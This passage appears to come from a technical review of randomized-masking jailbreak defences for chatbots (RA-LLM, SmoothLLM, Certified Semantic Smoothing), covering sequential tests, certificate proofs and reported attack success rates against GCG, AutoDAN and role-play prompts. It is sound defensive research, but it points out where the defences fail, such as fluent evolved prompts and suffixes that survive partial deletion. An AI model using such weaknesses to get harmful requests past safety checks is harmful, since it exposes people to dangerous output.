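The sequential probability ratio test, which Wald published in 1945, allows a decision after any observation and still controls both errors. The operator first chooses two values of θ that the test must tell apart, one on each side of the threshold. For t = 0.2, let them be 0.1 and 0.3. After i masks with S Fails, the likelihood ratio measures how much better 0.3 explains the results than 0.1 does:

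Λ = (0.3/0.1)^S × (0.7/0.9)^(i − S)

The ratio starts at 1. Each Fail multiplies it by 3 and each Pass by 7/9, so one Fail outweighs about four Passes. Let α be the tolerated chance of rejecting a prompt with θ = 0.1 and β the tolerated chance of releasing one with θ = 0.3. The test rejects when Λ reaches A, releases when it falls to B and otherwise draws another mask, where

A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α)

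With both error rates set at 5%, the thresholds are A = 19 and B = 1/19. If the first three masks are all Fails, Λ reaches 27, which is above A, and the prompt is rejected. If there are no Fails, Λ drops below B at the 12th mask, and the prompt passes.

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, which makes the average length of a run easier to calculate. The two boundaries are then ln 19 = 2.944 and −2.944. At θ = 0.1, the average step is 0.1 × 1.099 − 0.9 × 0.251 = −0.116. The run ends at the lower boundary 95% of the time and at the upper one 5% of the time, so its average end point is −2.650. Dividing that by the average step gives an average length of about 23 masks. At θ = 0.3, the average step is 0.154 and the average length is about 17 masks. By the normal approximation, a test with a fixed number of masks needs 39 for the same two error rates.

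The last mask usually moves Λ some way past the boundary, particularly when it is a Fail. The calculation ignores this, so the true averages are somewhat higher. Even so, if the observations are independent, no other test with the same error rates has a lower average at both chosen values.

The test does not guarantee its error rates for prompts with θ between 0.1 and 0.3. Near θ = 0.19, where the average step is zero, the two verdicts are about equally likely, and the same kind of approximation gives an average of about 31 masks. Individual runs can be much longer, so a working service would need a cap on the number of masks and a rule for what to do when a run reaches it.

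Researchers have already applied Wald's test to language models, though not for this defence. Lee and colleagues use it to decide when repeated answers to a problem agree well enough to stop sampling. On one set of competition mathematics problems, with OpenAI's o3-mini at medium effort, it matched the 90% accuracy of a 40-sample vote with 85% fewer tokens. However, their settings are extreme. They test a probability of 0.5 against 0.5001 and tolerate a β of about 0.95, which puts A at roughly 1.0005. In practice, the run stops once the most frequent answer is three ahead of the runner-up. One of two equally likely answers will also get three ahead, after nine samples on average, so the nominal 5% limit on false positives does not hold. Masking avoids part of this problem because the operator knows beforehand which outcome counts as a Fail, whereas Lee and colleagues identify the leading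 answer after seeing the data.

#### Sampling in stages

A second approach comes from randomized smoothing, a technique that adds random noise to an image many times and takes the classifier's most frequent answer. To certify that no alteration up to a given size can change that answer, researchers again have to show that a probability, here that of the answer, exceeds a known threshold.

In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) test each image in up to four stages, using 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples. After each stage, the procedure certifies the image, gives up because certification looks unlikely, or moves on to a larger, entirely new sample. Because repeated testing creates more chances for error, each of the s stages is allowed an error probability of only α/s, where α is the total permitted (the Bonferroni correction).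 In one setting, 75% of images needed only the first stage and 3% reached the last, and the average number of samples per image was a twentieth of the usual 100,000. The largest reduction they report is 55-fold.

#### Confidence sequences

Voráček removes the need to plan the stages by using a confidence sequence. This gives an interval after each observation, and the probability that every interval contains θ is at least 1 − α. An operator can therefore check the interval after every mask and stop as soon as it lies wholly on one side of t. The chance of a wrong verdict is at most α, whatever θ is and however long the run lasts.

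One of Voráček's two constructions recalculates an ordinary interval only when the sample has doubled, and allows the k-th recalculation an error of α/(k(k + 1)). These allowances add up to α over an endless run. The width of the interval after n observations then shrinks like

√( (ln(1/α) + ln ln n) / n )

The double logarithm comes from allowing the interval to be checked after every sample, however many are drawn. It grows extremely slowly, and Voráček shows that no confidence sequence can do better by more than a constant factor. The number of samples needed for a verdict therefore still grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap. In his measurements, halving the interval width from 0.02 to 0.01 raised the average number of samples about fourfold, from 49,198 to 197,628.

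In his other construction, a bettor plays against every candidate value of θ at once, at odds that would be fair if that candidate were true. The bettor starts with one unit of money and divides it between Fail and Pass according to the results so far, adding half a Fail and half a Pass to the count so that the stake is never all on one outcome. Against the true θ, the chance of the money ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The interval consists of the candidates against which the money has never reached that level.

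For α = 0.05, the bettor needs a 20-fold gain. Three Fails in a row multiply the money bet against the candidate value 0.2 by 39, so the prompt is rejected. If every mask gives a Pass, the gain first exceeds 20 at the 24th mask. The shortest possible runs under the different rules are as follows.

| Stopping rule | Passes in a row for release | Fails in a row for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Early exit, 4-Fail rule | 17 | 4 |
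| Early exit, 5-Fail rule | 16 | 5 |
| Wald's test, 0.1 against 0.3 | 12 | 3 |
| Betting confidence sequence, t = 0.2 | 24 | 3 |

Wald's test releases a prompt sooner because it only has to distinguish θ = 0.1 from θ = 0.3, while the confidence sequence has to rule out every θ above 0.2, including 0.201. The confidence sequence would be slower than the default for ordinary users, but its verdicts would have a stated error rate, unlike the default's.

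Voráček compared both constructions with the staged method on images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, at an error rate of 0.1%. These are the average numbers of samples per verdict for three sizes of alteration:

| Method | Size 0.5 | Size 1.25 | Size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Doubling | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

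The gain varies with the classifier. For the smallest alteration, betting needed little more than a quarter of the samples here, but just over half (2,206 against 4,150) when Voráček repeated the experiment with a retrained model. Nobody seems to have measured how many masks a confidence sequence would save or add on jailbreak prompts, which depends on how many real prompts have a θ near t.

### When one error costs more than the other

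The calculation so far weights both kinds of wrong verdict equally. A wrongful refusal annoys a user, while a wrongful release may give someone dangerous instructions. But harmless requests are presumably far more common than harmful ones, so even a small rate of wrongful refusals can affect many people.

The likelihood ratio shows how these considerations set the cutoff. Suppose every harmless prompt has θ = 0.1, every attack has θ = 0.3, and one in 100 prompts reaching the masking stage is an attack. Five Fails in 20 are 5.6 times as likely from an attack as from a harmless prompt, and each further Fail multiplies this ratio by 27/7, or about 3.9. To minimise expected harm, the operator should multiply the ratio by the odds of an attack (1 to 99) and by how many times worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful rejection, and reject the prompt if the result exceeds 1. If the two errors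 are equally bad, rejection requires at least eight Fails. If a wrongful release is ten times as bad, it requires six, and if 100 times as bad, four. These figures are only illustrative, because real prompts do not come in two kinds with known θ, but they show that anyone who chooses a cutoff of four or five is already making a judgement about how bad each error is.

Cao and colleagues make this trade by changing t. They suggest 0.35 for services that put harmless users first, and a different t where security comes first. If 0.35 is read as a cutoff of eight Fails, it lowers the rejection rate at θ = 0.2 from 37% to 3%. At θ = 0.4 the rate drops from 95% to 58%, so attacks that the default almost always catches would often get through.

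Wald's test can use a different rate for each error without moving the threshold. Lowering β from 5% to 1% while keeping α at 5% reduces B to about 0.011. A prompt without a Fail then has to pass 19 masks instead of 12, while three Fails in a row are still enough for rejection. This makes the test take longer, mostly on prompts that turn out to be harmless.

### A third verdict

The default algorithm has to decide after 20 masks even if the evidence is weak. It could instead be allowed to return a verdict of "uncertain". If the operator requires one-sided 95% confidence that θ is below 0.2 for release, or above 0.2 for rejection, 20 masks support release only with no Fails and rejection only with eight or more. With one to seven Fails, the verdict is "uncertain".

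| True θ | Release | Uncertain | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.33 | under 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | under 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | under 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | under 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

Wrong verdicts almost disappear, but a third of prompts with θ = 0.02 now need further treatment. Using more masks takes the fewest resources. In a two-stage scheme with the Bonferroni correction, the cutoff for rejection in the first stage rises from eight Fails to nine. A second stage of 100 fresh masks would leave only counts from 12 to 28 undecided. A prompt with θ = 0.02 would use 53 masks on average under this scheme, compared with 17 under the default with early exit.

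Undecided cases could go to a person. Karnam and Joshi (2026), in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tried this for messages that may show a risk of self-harm, where a missed case is much worse than a false alarm. Their system asks a model repeatedly to label a message safe, unsafe or in need of escalation, and stops when one label is clearly ahead. If it reaches its limit on calls first, the message moves to the next of three model reviewers and finally to a clinician. As in the masking problem, the number of calls grows as the inverse square of the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels.

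With a limit of 10 or 50 calls per reviewer, no label could get clearly ahead, and the system sent every message to a clinician. The 50-call version used more tokens than the 100-call version because all three reviewers used all 50 calls on each message without reaching a decision. With a limit of 100 calls, about 4% of messages in the main test set went to a clinician, and the average was 80 to 90 calls per message.

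Karnam and Joshi report that false alarms fell by 40% compared with a single call, from 15.9% of safe messages to 9.5%. Those rates are 7 of 44 messages and 4 of 42, and their confidence intervals overlap widely. The system labelled 28% to 30% of unsafe messages as safe at every budget that produced any labels. Karnam and Joshi examined these missed messages and attributed them mainly to faulty labels in the test set.

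## Proofs: what the failure probability guarantees about an attacked prompt

More masks bring θ̂ closer to θ, but this helps against attackers only if attacked prompts have a high θ. Theorem 3.1 of Cao and colleagues applies when an attacker inserts a block of M tokens at any position in a harmful request. It gives a condition under which θ for the resulting prompt exceeds the threshold t, whatever those M tokens are.

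### The theorem and its proof

Let L be the length of the attacked prompt, so that the request has L − M tokens, and let each mask keep k of the L tokens as before. The proof compares the attacked prompt with a padded one, in which M filler tokens replace the attacker's, and applies the same mask to both. If the mask deletes all M of these tokens, the two shortened texts are identical, so the model is equally likely to refuse either. If at least one survives, the texts differ, and the proof assumes the worst case, in which the model refuses the padded version and answers the attacked one.

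The attacked prompt's θ can therefore be lower than the padded prompt's by no more than the share of masks that leave at least one added token in place. Call that share c:

c = 1 − C(L − M, k) / C(L, k)

The fraction is the share of masks that take all k kept tokens from the request itself. If θ for the padded prompt is above t + c, then θ for the attacked prompt is above t, and the exact rule rejects it. Since nobody knows where an attacker will insert the tokens, the theorem requires the condition on the padded prompt to hold for every position.

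For example, take a 19-token request with one added token. Each mask deletes 6 of the 20 tokens, so it deletes the added one with probability 0.3. So c = 0.7, and with t = 0.2 the padded prompt needs a θ above 0.9.

The same reasoning works without the filler, and the result is slightly better. Let φ be the share of refusals among random k-token fragments of the bare request. Masks that delete every added token leave exactly such fragments, and the other masks cannot contribute less than zero to θ, so:

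θ for the attacked prompt ≥ (1 − c)φ

This bound is never weaker than the theorem's. In the example, it requires φ to be above two thirds, whereas the theorem requires θ to be above 0.9 for the padded prompt. It also covers tokens that the attacker scatters through the request, and a researcher can check it by testing only fragments of the request.

### Why the guarantee stops at one token

No probability can exceed 1, so the theorem's condition can hold only if t + c is below 1, which means the chance that a mask deletes every added token must be greater than t. The filler-free bound has the same limit, because φ cannot exceed 1 either. The chance of deleting every added token is close to p^M for a long prompt and, apart from rounding, lower for a shorter one.

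| Added tokens | Chance of deleting all of them at p = 0.3 | Dropping ratio needed for t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | above 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.09 | above 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.002 | above 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | above 0.85 |
| 20 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | above 0.92 |

With the default settings, the theorem can guarantee the rejection of a prompt with one added token but not of a prompt with two, even if the model always refuses the request. GCG suffixes typically have 20 tokens. If the request is shorter than 47 tokens, a mask at p = 0.3 deletes fewer than 20 tokens from the prompt, so it cannot remove the whole suffix.

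Raising the dropping ratio can leave too little of a request to distinguish it from a harmless question. For a 23-token request with a 20-token suffix, the chance of deleting the whole suffix exceeds 0.2 only if each mask keeps no more than two of the 43 tokens. Even then, the model would have to refuse at least 71% of the two-token fragments of the request. A model that refuses fragments such as "how a" would also refuse fragments of harmless questions.

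Yet the defence does work against long suffixes. On Vicuna, Cao and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of GCG prompts from 98.7% to 10.7%. To see how this is possible, let ψ be the share of refusals among the masks that leave at least one added token in place. Then:

θ = (1 − c)φ + cψ

For a 20-token suffix at p = 0.3, the first term is nearly zero, so θ is about equal to ψ. The proof must allow for ψ = 0 because it covers every possible attack. In practice, gibberish suffixes often stop working when a third of their tokens are missing, and the exact rule rejects the prompt as long as ψ exceeds 0.2. The protection against long suffixes therefore depends on the attacks people have tried being fragile. The theorem does not rule out an attack whose surviving pieces still work, and such an attack would have a low ψ.

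### Adding the sampling error

The proof shows only that the exact θ is above the threshold t, so the sampled estimate θ̂ can still fall below t even where the theorem applies.

If the model refuses every fragment of the 19-token request, so that φ = 1, the attacked prompt has a θ of at least 0.3. This is the best guarantee at the default settings, but if θ is exactly 0.3, the five-Fail rule still releases the prompt in 24% of runs with 20 masks. By Hoeffding's inequality, using 150 masks brings the chance of wrongly releasing it below 5%.

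φ also has to be estimated from a sample, and a cautious researcher would replace it with a lower confidence limit. If the model refuses all of eight random fragments, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson limit is 0.05^(1/8), or 0.69, which is just above the required two thirds. (Checking the theorem's own condition would take 29 refusals out of 29 at each of the 20 insertion points, or 580 trials.) However, a φ of 0.69 guarantees only that θ is at least 0.206. This is so close to the threshold that, by Hoeffding's inequality, each prompt needs nearly 38,000 masks. If the model refuses 100 fragments out of 100, the limit rises to 0.97, θ is at least 0.29, and 181 masks are enough. The fragments can be tested once per request, so it makes sense to run more trials at that stage. The total chance of error is at most 10%, with 5% for a misleading limit on φ and 5% for an unlucky set of masks.

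### The argument's origin in image and text classifiers

Cao and colleagues took part of their proof from RanMASK, a defence for text classifiers that adapted randomized ablation, a method for images. Both earlier methods certify much larger attacks than RA-LLM's theorem does, mainly because they hide far more of the input.

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, trained classifiers on images with most of the pixels hidden. To classify a new image, the system hides random pixels many times and takes the most frequent answer. If an attacker alters some pixels, the probability of any answer changes by at most the chance that at least one altered pixel stays visible. This chance is c, with pixels in place of tokens. The answer is safe if its probability minus c is above one half.

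On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, the best setting dropped 94% of the pixels, leaving 45 visible, and the system still recognised 96.7% of the digits. For more than half of the test images, Levine and Feizi could certify that no change to eight or fewer pixels would alter the answer. With eight altered pixels, c is about 0.38, so the classifier has to be right on at least 88% of the masked versions for that guarantee. The attack they tried needed to alter 31 pixels in the median image. The certificate therefore understated the actual robustness by a wide margin, as expected when a proof assumes the worst about every visible alteration.

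They also handled the two sampling problems separately. The certificate holds "with probability at least 1 − α" and applies to the answer that an unlimited number of masks would give. For the answer from a finite sample, they used another procedure that has its own error rate and may abstain when the vote is close.

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* applied the method to text with RanMASK. They replaced hidden words with a special symbol already used to train classifiers such as BERT, which learn partly by guessing hidden words. They certified over half of the texts in a collection of news stories against any change of five words, and over half of a set of sentiment-labelled sentences against any change of two. The certificates again depended on heavy masking. *MaskPure*, a paper on a later defence, lists RanMASK's median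 certificate on the news stories at several masking rates: one word with 40% of the text hidden, two with 60% and five with 90%. Accuracy fell only from 96.2% to 91.1%, presumably because a few words are often enough to tell a sports story from a business one. Recognising a harmful request from a tenth of its words is likely to be harder.

Zeng and colleagues also tightened the bound by multiplying c by β, the probability that the classifier gives the answer in question for the unaltered text when at least one of the words to be altered is visible. If the classifier already errs often on such masks, the attacker has fewer correct votes to remove. With an exact β, this improvement is the same as leaving out the filler in RA-LLM's theorem.

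The value of β depends on which words the attacker alters, but *MaskPure* (2024) follows RanMASK in approximating it by the answer's overall probability. A sensible attacker would alter the most informative words, and the classifier is more likely to be right when those are visible. The true β is then higher than the approximation, so a certificate based on it could overstate the classifier's robustness. Setting β to 1, as Levine and Feizi in effect do, avoids this risk. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the masking argument from classification to search engines, to show that altered documents cannot rise into the top results.

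### Certified Semantic Smoothing

In February 2026, Cheng and colleagues brought the method back to chatbots with Certified Semantic Smoothing (CSS). It differs from RA-LLM in what it masks, how it hides tokens and how it counts the votes.

Besides the user's words, a chatbot receives general instructions from the operator and a chat template that marks where each speaker's turn begins. Masking parts of the instructions or template could confuse the model for reasons unrelated to the request, so CSS masks only the user's tokens. The proof still works as long as the attacker cannot alter the instructions or template.

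RA-LLM deletes tokens and closes the gaps, which changes the position of every later token. CSS keeps each token in place and blocks the model's attention to the hidden ones. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones. CSS adds no unfamiliar mask symbol to the text, and the model can process the protected opening of the prompt once and reuse the result for every mask.

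Masked prompts are rare in training data, and language models handle them badly. Cheng and colleagues therefore retrain the model, a step that RA-LLM does not require. They mask varying shares of the tokens in the training prompts so that the model learns to recognise a harmful request from fragments.

CSS counts refusals and compliant answers over all masks and takes the majority as its verdict. It computes a Clopper-Pearson lower limit for the majority's probability at α = 0.001 and abstains if that limit is not above one half. Otherwise it reports the verdict with a certified radius, the number of tokens an attacker could alter without changing the verdict. Because the bound on θ works in both directions, the operator can compute the radius for the prompt that arrives. If an attacker made that prompt by replacing no more tokens than the radius, the unknown original would have received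 the same verdict.

Cheng and colleagues tested CSS on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and used 100,000 masks per prompt for the certificates. These are their results against GCG attacks:

| Setting | Attack success | Accuracy on harmless tasks | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.2% | 96.5% | 0 |
| CSS, 70% of tokens kept | 1.2% | 94.1% | 14.6 tokens |
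| CSS, 50% kept | 0.5% | 86.5% | 18.4 tokens |
| CSS, 30% kept | 0.1% | 68.2% | 22.5 tokens |

The measurements in the first two columns of results show a large drop in attack success, with a small downside, when the mask keeps 70% of the tokens, although the comparison combines the effects of masking and retraining. The reported response time of 1.95 seconds presumably comes from a much smaller sample, since 100,000 model runs per prompt could hardly finish that quickly. The certified radii in the last column depend on a formula that contains an error.

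### The missing 1 in the certificate

Let the margin be the majority's probability minus the runner-up's, and let c be the chance that a mask leaves at least one altered token visible. An attacker can take at most c away from the majority and add at most c to the runner-up, so the margin shrinks by at most 2c. The verdict is safe if the margin is greater than 2c. Levine and Feizi give the same condition for images, and Cheng and colleagues derive it correctly in their proof, where it takes the form

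margin > 2(1 − P(Z = 0))

with P(Z = 0) as the chance that no altered token is visible. The proof then claims that this gives the inequality stated in their theorem, which is

margin > 1 − 2P(Z = 0)

The right-hand side is too small by 1. A later proposition in the same paper has the correct version, but the theorem and the algorithm that computes the certified radius use the faulty one.

An example from the paper shows that the faulty condition fails. Cheng and colleagues describe a model with a hidden flaw that makes it switch its answer whenever it sees a certain trigger token. Suppose it refuses every masked version of a prompt, giving a margin of 1, and each mask keeps 70% of the tokens. An attacker then replaces one token with the trigger. P(Z = 0) is 0.3, so the faulty condition requires a margin above 0.4 and certifies the refusal. But 70% of the masks leave the trigger visible, so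 the majority switches to compliance. The correct condition requires a margin above 1.4, which no prompt can have.

The correct condition therefore cannot certify even one altered token when the mask keeps 70% of the tokens. The next table compares the largest radius each condition allows for a long prompt, if all 100,000 masks agree, with the median radii Cheng and colleagues report.

| Share of tokens kept | Correct condition | Faulty condition | Reported median |
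|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 90 | 28 |
| 30% | 1 | 26 | 21 |
| 50% | 0 | 13 | 15 |
| 70% | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| 90% | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Every reported median is larger than the correct condition allows. At 50% and 70%, the medians exceed even the faulty condition's maximum, so the faulty formula alone cannot explain them. The average radius of 14.6 tokens at 70% is about twice that maximum. The paper's discussion also disagrees with its tables in places. For example, the discussion gives SmoothLLM a certified accuracy of 4.2%, but the table lists 4.2 as its radius and 62.1% as its certified accuracy. The radii and certified accuracies are best set aside until Cheng and colleagues publish a correction, but the measured attack success rates do not depend on the formula.

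Even after a correction, the proof would cover only replaced tokens, because it compares two prompts of equal length position by position. The paper's threat model also includes inserted and deleted tokens, and a GCG suffix is an insertion. Nor would the certificate be the "deterministic certificate of safety" described in the abstract, because it rests on a lower limit estimated from samples. With α = 0.001, that limit may be too high in up to one run in 1,000, so the certificate would have 99.9% confidence, just as Levine and Feizi's certificates have 95% confidence.

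### The smallest vote that can certify anything

Very small samples cannot support such a certificate even if every mask gives the same result. When all n votes agree, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit for the majority's probability is α^(1/n), which exceeds one half only if n > log₂(1/α).

A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5%, or 1/40, in each tail. Since log₂ 40 is about 5.3, the smallest sufficient vote is six out of six. CSS uses a one-sided error rate of 0.1%, or 1/1,000. Since log₂ 1,000 is just under 10, the smallest sufficient vote is then ten out of ten. With nine masks or fewer, CSS would abstain on every prompt.

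These votes establish only that the majority is real for the prompt as it stands. Certifying a radius above zero takes more votes, because the lower limit must exceed one half by at least c. If each mask keeps 10% of a long prompt, certifying one altered token at the 0.1% level takes 14 unanimous votes, and certifying six takes 217.

RA-LLM's threshold of 0.2 makes it easier to justify rejecting a prompt and harder to justify releasing one. At the same 0.1% level, five Fails in a row show that θ is above 0.2, but it takes 31 Passes in a row to show that θ is below 0.2.

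### Certificates that assume fragile attacks

The masking proofs don't account for partial damage to an attack, so they guarantee nothing about most real attacks. SmoothLLM's certificate instead relies on an assumption about how much damage an attack can survive. Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix always fails once at least h of its characters have changed. They call such a suffix "k-unstable", but h replaces their k here because k already stands for the kept tokens.

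Under this assumption, a randomly altered copy in SmoothLLM defeats the attack whenever at least h of its changes land in the suffix. Counting the ways this can happen gives the probability for a single copy. Because the copies are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability that at least half of them defeat the attack, which is enough for the defence to succeed. Robey and colleagues call the assumption a simplification, though they cite measurements in support of it.

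Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested it with two attacks, GCG and PAIR, on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a request in ordinary prose until it works. As the number of changed characters grew, attack success declined gradually and did not drop to zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered changes, the fitted curve was

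success rate after h changes = 0.292 × e^(−0.376h) + 0.013

They therefore replaced the strict assumption with a measured one, that after at least h changes the attack still succeeds with probability at most ε. The chance that one copy defeats the attack is then at least (1 − ε) times the chance that h or more changes land in the suffix.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time and accepts an ε of 0.05. The fitted curve falls to 0.05 at h = 5.49, which rounds up to 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy. At least six changes land in the suffix 98% of the time, so one copy defeats the attack with a probability of at least 0.93. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies, which give over 99.99% by their formula, but three would already give 98.6%.

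The result depends heavily on how the defence makes its changes. When SmoothLLM instead replaces one run of consecutive characters, the fitted curve falls to 5% only at about 28 changed characters and levels off at 4.3%, so the 24 changes in the worked case would not meet the same target.

A more serious weakness is the source of ε. The binomial formula needs the success rate of the particular suffix in the prompt, but the fitted curve gives an average over many attacks. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive any amount of damage and the other 95% survive none. The average success rate is 5%, as required. But a durable suffix succeeds on every copy, so the defence works at most 95% of the time, however many copies it uses. The formula's figure of over 99.99% would then seriously overstate the protection. Measuring how much the success rate varies between suffixes, as well as its average, would show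 how far the extra copies can be trusted.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra warn that their fitted curves may not hold for other models and attacks, and they assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defence. The certificate also guarantees nothing if an attack can still work after more changes than SmoothLLM makes, which *Breaking the Assumptions* predicts for attacks that rely on meaning, such as a persuasive story.

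The same approach could fill part of the gap in RA-LLM's theorem. With a 23-token request and a 20-token suffix, each default mask deletes 13 tokens, so no mask can delete the whole suffix, but 99% of masks delete at least three of its tokens. If the model refused half of the prompts that lost at least three suffix tokens, θ would be at least 0.49, well above the threshold. The measurement would have to count refusals, because the alignment check returns a Pass when a masked prompt gets a harmless but confused answer.

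## Controlled experiments: what the number of masks, the dropping ratio and the threshold do

The theorem guarantees nothing for a suffix of 20 tokens, so the case for RA-LLM rests on how it performs against real attack prompts. Cao and colleagues measured this in 2023 on two open models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Guanaco, and, for one type of attack, on GPT-3.5. All three models are long out of date, so the results show how the method did with the models and attacks of its time.

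### Attack success and harmless questions

The experiments began with 150 harmful requests for which a search program had already found a working gibberish suffix. Cao and colleagues later added several kinds of fluent attack. For the harmless set they picked 150 questions at random from MS MARCO, a collection of questions that people had typed into the Bing search engine. An attack counted as a success if the model gave a meaningful answer without any refusal text. With the default settings (20 masks, p = 0.3, t = 0.2), the attack success rates (ASR) were:

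| Type of attack | Vicuna, no defence | Vicuna, RA-LLM | Guanaco, no defence | Guanaco, RA-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish suffix, optimised for one request | 98.7% | 10.7% | 96.0% | 6.7% |
| Gibberish suffix, optimised for many requests | 83.3% | 11.3% | 78.7% | 8.7% |
| Handwritten role-play | 98.7% | 12.0% | 94.7% | 9.3% |
| Fluent prompt, refined by a second model | 98.0% | 16.0% | 98.0% | 12.7% |
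| Fluent prompt, evolved from a handwritten one | 90.7% | 42.0% | 98.7% | 16.7% |

On GPT-3.5, the handwritten prompts went from 82.0% to 8.0%.

The prompts in the last row come from AutoDAN, a program that evolves new jailbreak prompts from a handwritten one. On Vicuna they still worked 42.0% of the time with the defence on, and prompts from a variant of the program worked 41.3% of the time. The reduction to "around 10% or less" stated in the paper's abstract roughly holds for the suffixes and the handwritten prompts, but not for AutoDAN's. Long fluent prompts probably withstand deletion better because they repeat the same point several times, so losing 30% of the words seldom removes it. It is unclear why Guanaco did so much better than Vicuna.

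One printed example suggests another weakness. When many words were deleted from a role-play prompt, the model replied with a vague offer to help with any questions. The deletion had broken the attack, but the reply contains no apology or refusal, so the alignment check would presumably have returned Pass.

With RA-LLM, the benign answering rate (BAR) fell from 99.3% to 98.7% on Vicuna (one fewer answer out of 150) and from 95.3% to 92.0% on Guanaco (five fewer), and stayed at 99.3% on GPT-3.5. The search queries from MS MARCO are a fairly easy test because few of them sound dangerous. Masking might make a harmless question sound dangerous, for example by removing "computer" from a question about how to kill a computer process, but MS MARCO probably contains few such questions.

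Cao and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defence. Repeating the suffix makes it harder for a mask to delete every copy, but it backfired:

| Copies of the suffix | No defence | RA-LLM | Share of working attacks that got past the masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 46% | 5% | 11% |
| 3 | 34% | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | 31% | 3% | 10% |

The last column gives the defended rate divided by the undefended one. This ratio shows no clear trend, so ASR under RA-LLM is lower because repetition weakens the attack itself, not because masking blocks more of it. Two attack programs run directly against the defended model found no working prompt, and an attempt to optimise a suffix under random deletion did not converge. These results are mildly encouraging, but they come from only a few attempts by the people who designed the defence.

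A filter that rejects prompts with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability, does better than random masking on gibberish and takes much less computation. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, this filter stopped every optimised suffix on Vicuna and took 1.45 seconds per prompt, but it let every handwritten prompt through. Random masking is therefore worth the extra computation mainly against fluent attacks.

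### What each setting trades

Cao and colleagues then varied p, t and n one at a time, using Vicuna and the optimised suffixes.

The dropping ratio p changes θ itself. Raising p lowered the ASR further but also significantly lowered the BAR, because heavier masks break more harmless questions as well as more attack suffixes. At p = 0.5, a 13-token question loses six or seven tokens instead of four. Lowering p preserved the harmless questions but let more attacks through. Adding masks cannot make up for a p that puts θ on the wrong side of the threshold.

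Changing t does not affect θ, only the cutoff for rejecting a prompt. Very low values made the defence reject harmless questions that had become confusing, while very high values let most attacks through. At t = 0.35, the BAR on Vicuna did not decrease from the undefended 99.3%, and the ASR was 15.3%. Compared with the default, the model answered one more harmless question and the defence let seven more attacks through.

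Those counts also show roughly how θ̂ was distributed across the attack prompts. Of the 150 prompts, 148 worked on the undefended model, 23 got past the defence at t = 0.35 and 16 at t = 0.2. If both runs used the same masks, θ̂ was above 0.35 for 125 of the 148 prompts (84%), between the two thresholds for seven (5%), and at or below 0.2 for 16 (11%). Relatively few prompts therefore had an estimate just above the default threshold.

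With 10 or 15 masks instead of 20, Cao and colleagues report a BAR close to 100% and a "relatively low" ASR, and they suggest using fewer masks to save computation. The number of masks would make little difference if θ is far from the threshold, because a few masks are then enough.

The running times also support this. With early exit, the defence averaged 3.93 seconds per attack prompt on Vicuna, enough for about 8.5 trials. Prompts that get through need 17 to 20 trials. If the timed prompts got through at the same 10.7% rate, the rejected ones needed about 7.4 trials to reach four Fails, so the model refused roughly half of their masked versions. The same calculation for Guanaco gives 5.2 trials and a refusal share of about three quarters. Both shares are well above 0.2, and Guanaco has the higher share but the lower ASR.

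SmoothLLM is a more extreme case of a small sample. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that it can improve robustness up to 20-fold with a single additional query. But that figure is for the most favourable case, and SmoothLLM is a different defence, so the result is little evidence of how many masks RA-LLM needs.

Even the direct comparison of 10, 15 and 20 masks mixes two effects, because changing n at a fixed t also shifts the effective threshold. Going from 20 masks to 10 makes the defence slightly more lenient if it rejects a prompt only when more than 20% of the results are Fails, and slightly stricter if exactly 20% is enough, as in the early-exit rule.

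### What 150 prompts can show

An ASR of 10.7% is 16 successes in 150, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 7% to 17%. For AutoDAN on Vicuna, with 63 successes, the interval is 34% to 50%, so sampling error does not explain that weakness. The drops in BAR are small but uncertain. Guanaco failed to answer five of the 143 harmless questions it would otherwise have answered, which is compatible with a true loss of 1.5% to 8%.

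A sample of 150 prompts is too small to detect small differences in ASR between values of n. Suppose 16 of 150 attacks succeed with 20 masks. If the run with 10 masks used a separate set of 150 prompts, at least 29 attacks would have to succeed, an ASR of about 19%, for a standard test at the 5% level to detect a difference. Comparing verdicts on the same prompts is more sensitive. It would be enough for six prompts to change from reject to release, with none changing the other way. But this comparison requires the verdict for each prompt, and Cao and colleagues report only totals.

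The ablation is also limited to one model, Vicuna, and one attack type, optimised suffixes. The θ of these prompts appears to be mostly well above the threshold, where n matters least. AutoDAN prompts on the same model would have been a harder test. More masks would have caught some of the 63 successes if many of them had a θ slightly above 0.2, but would not have helped if their θ was near zero.

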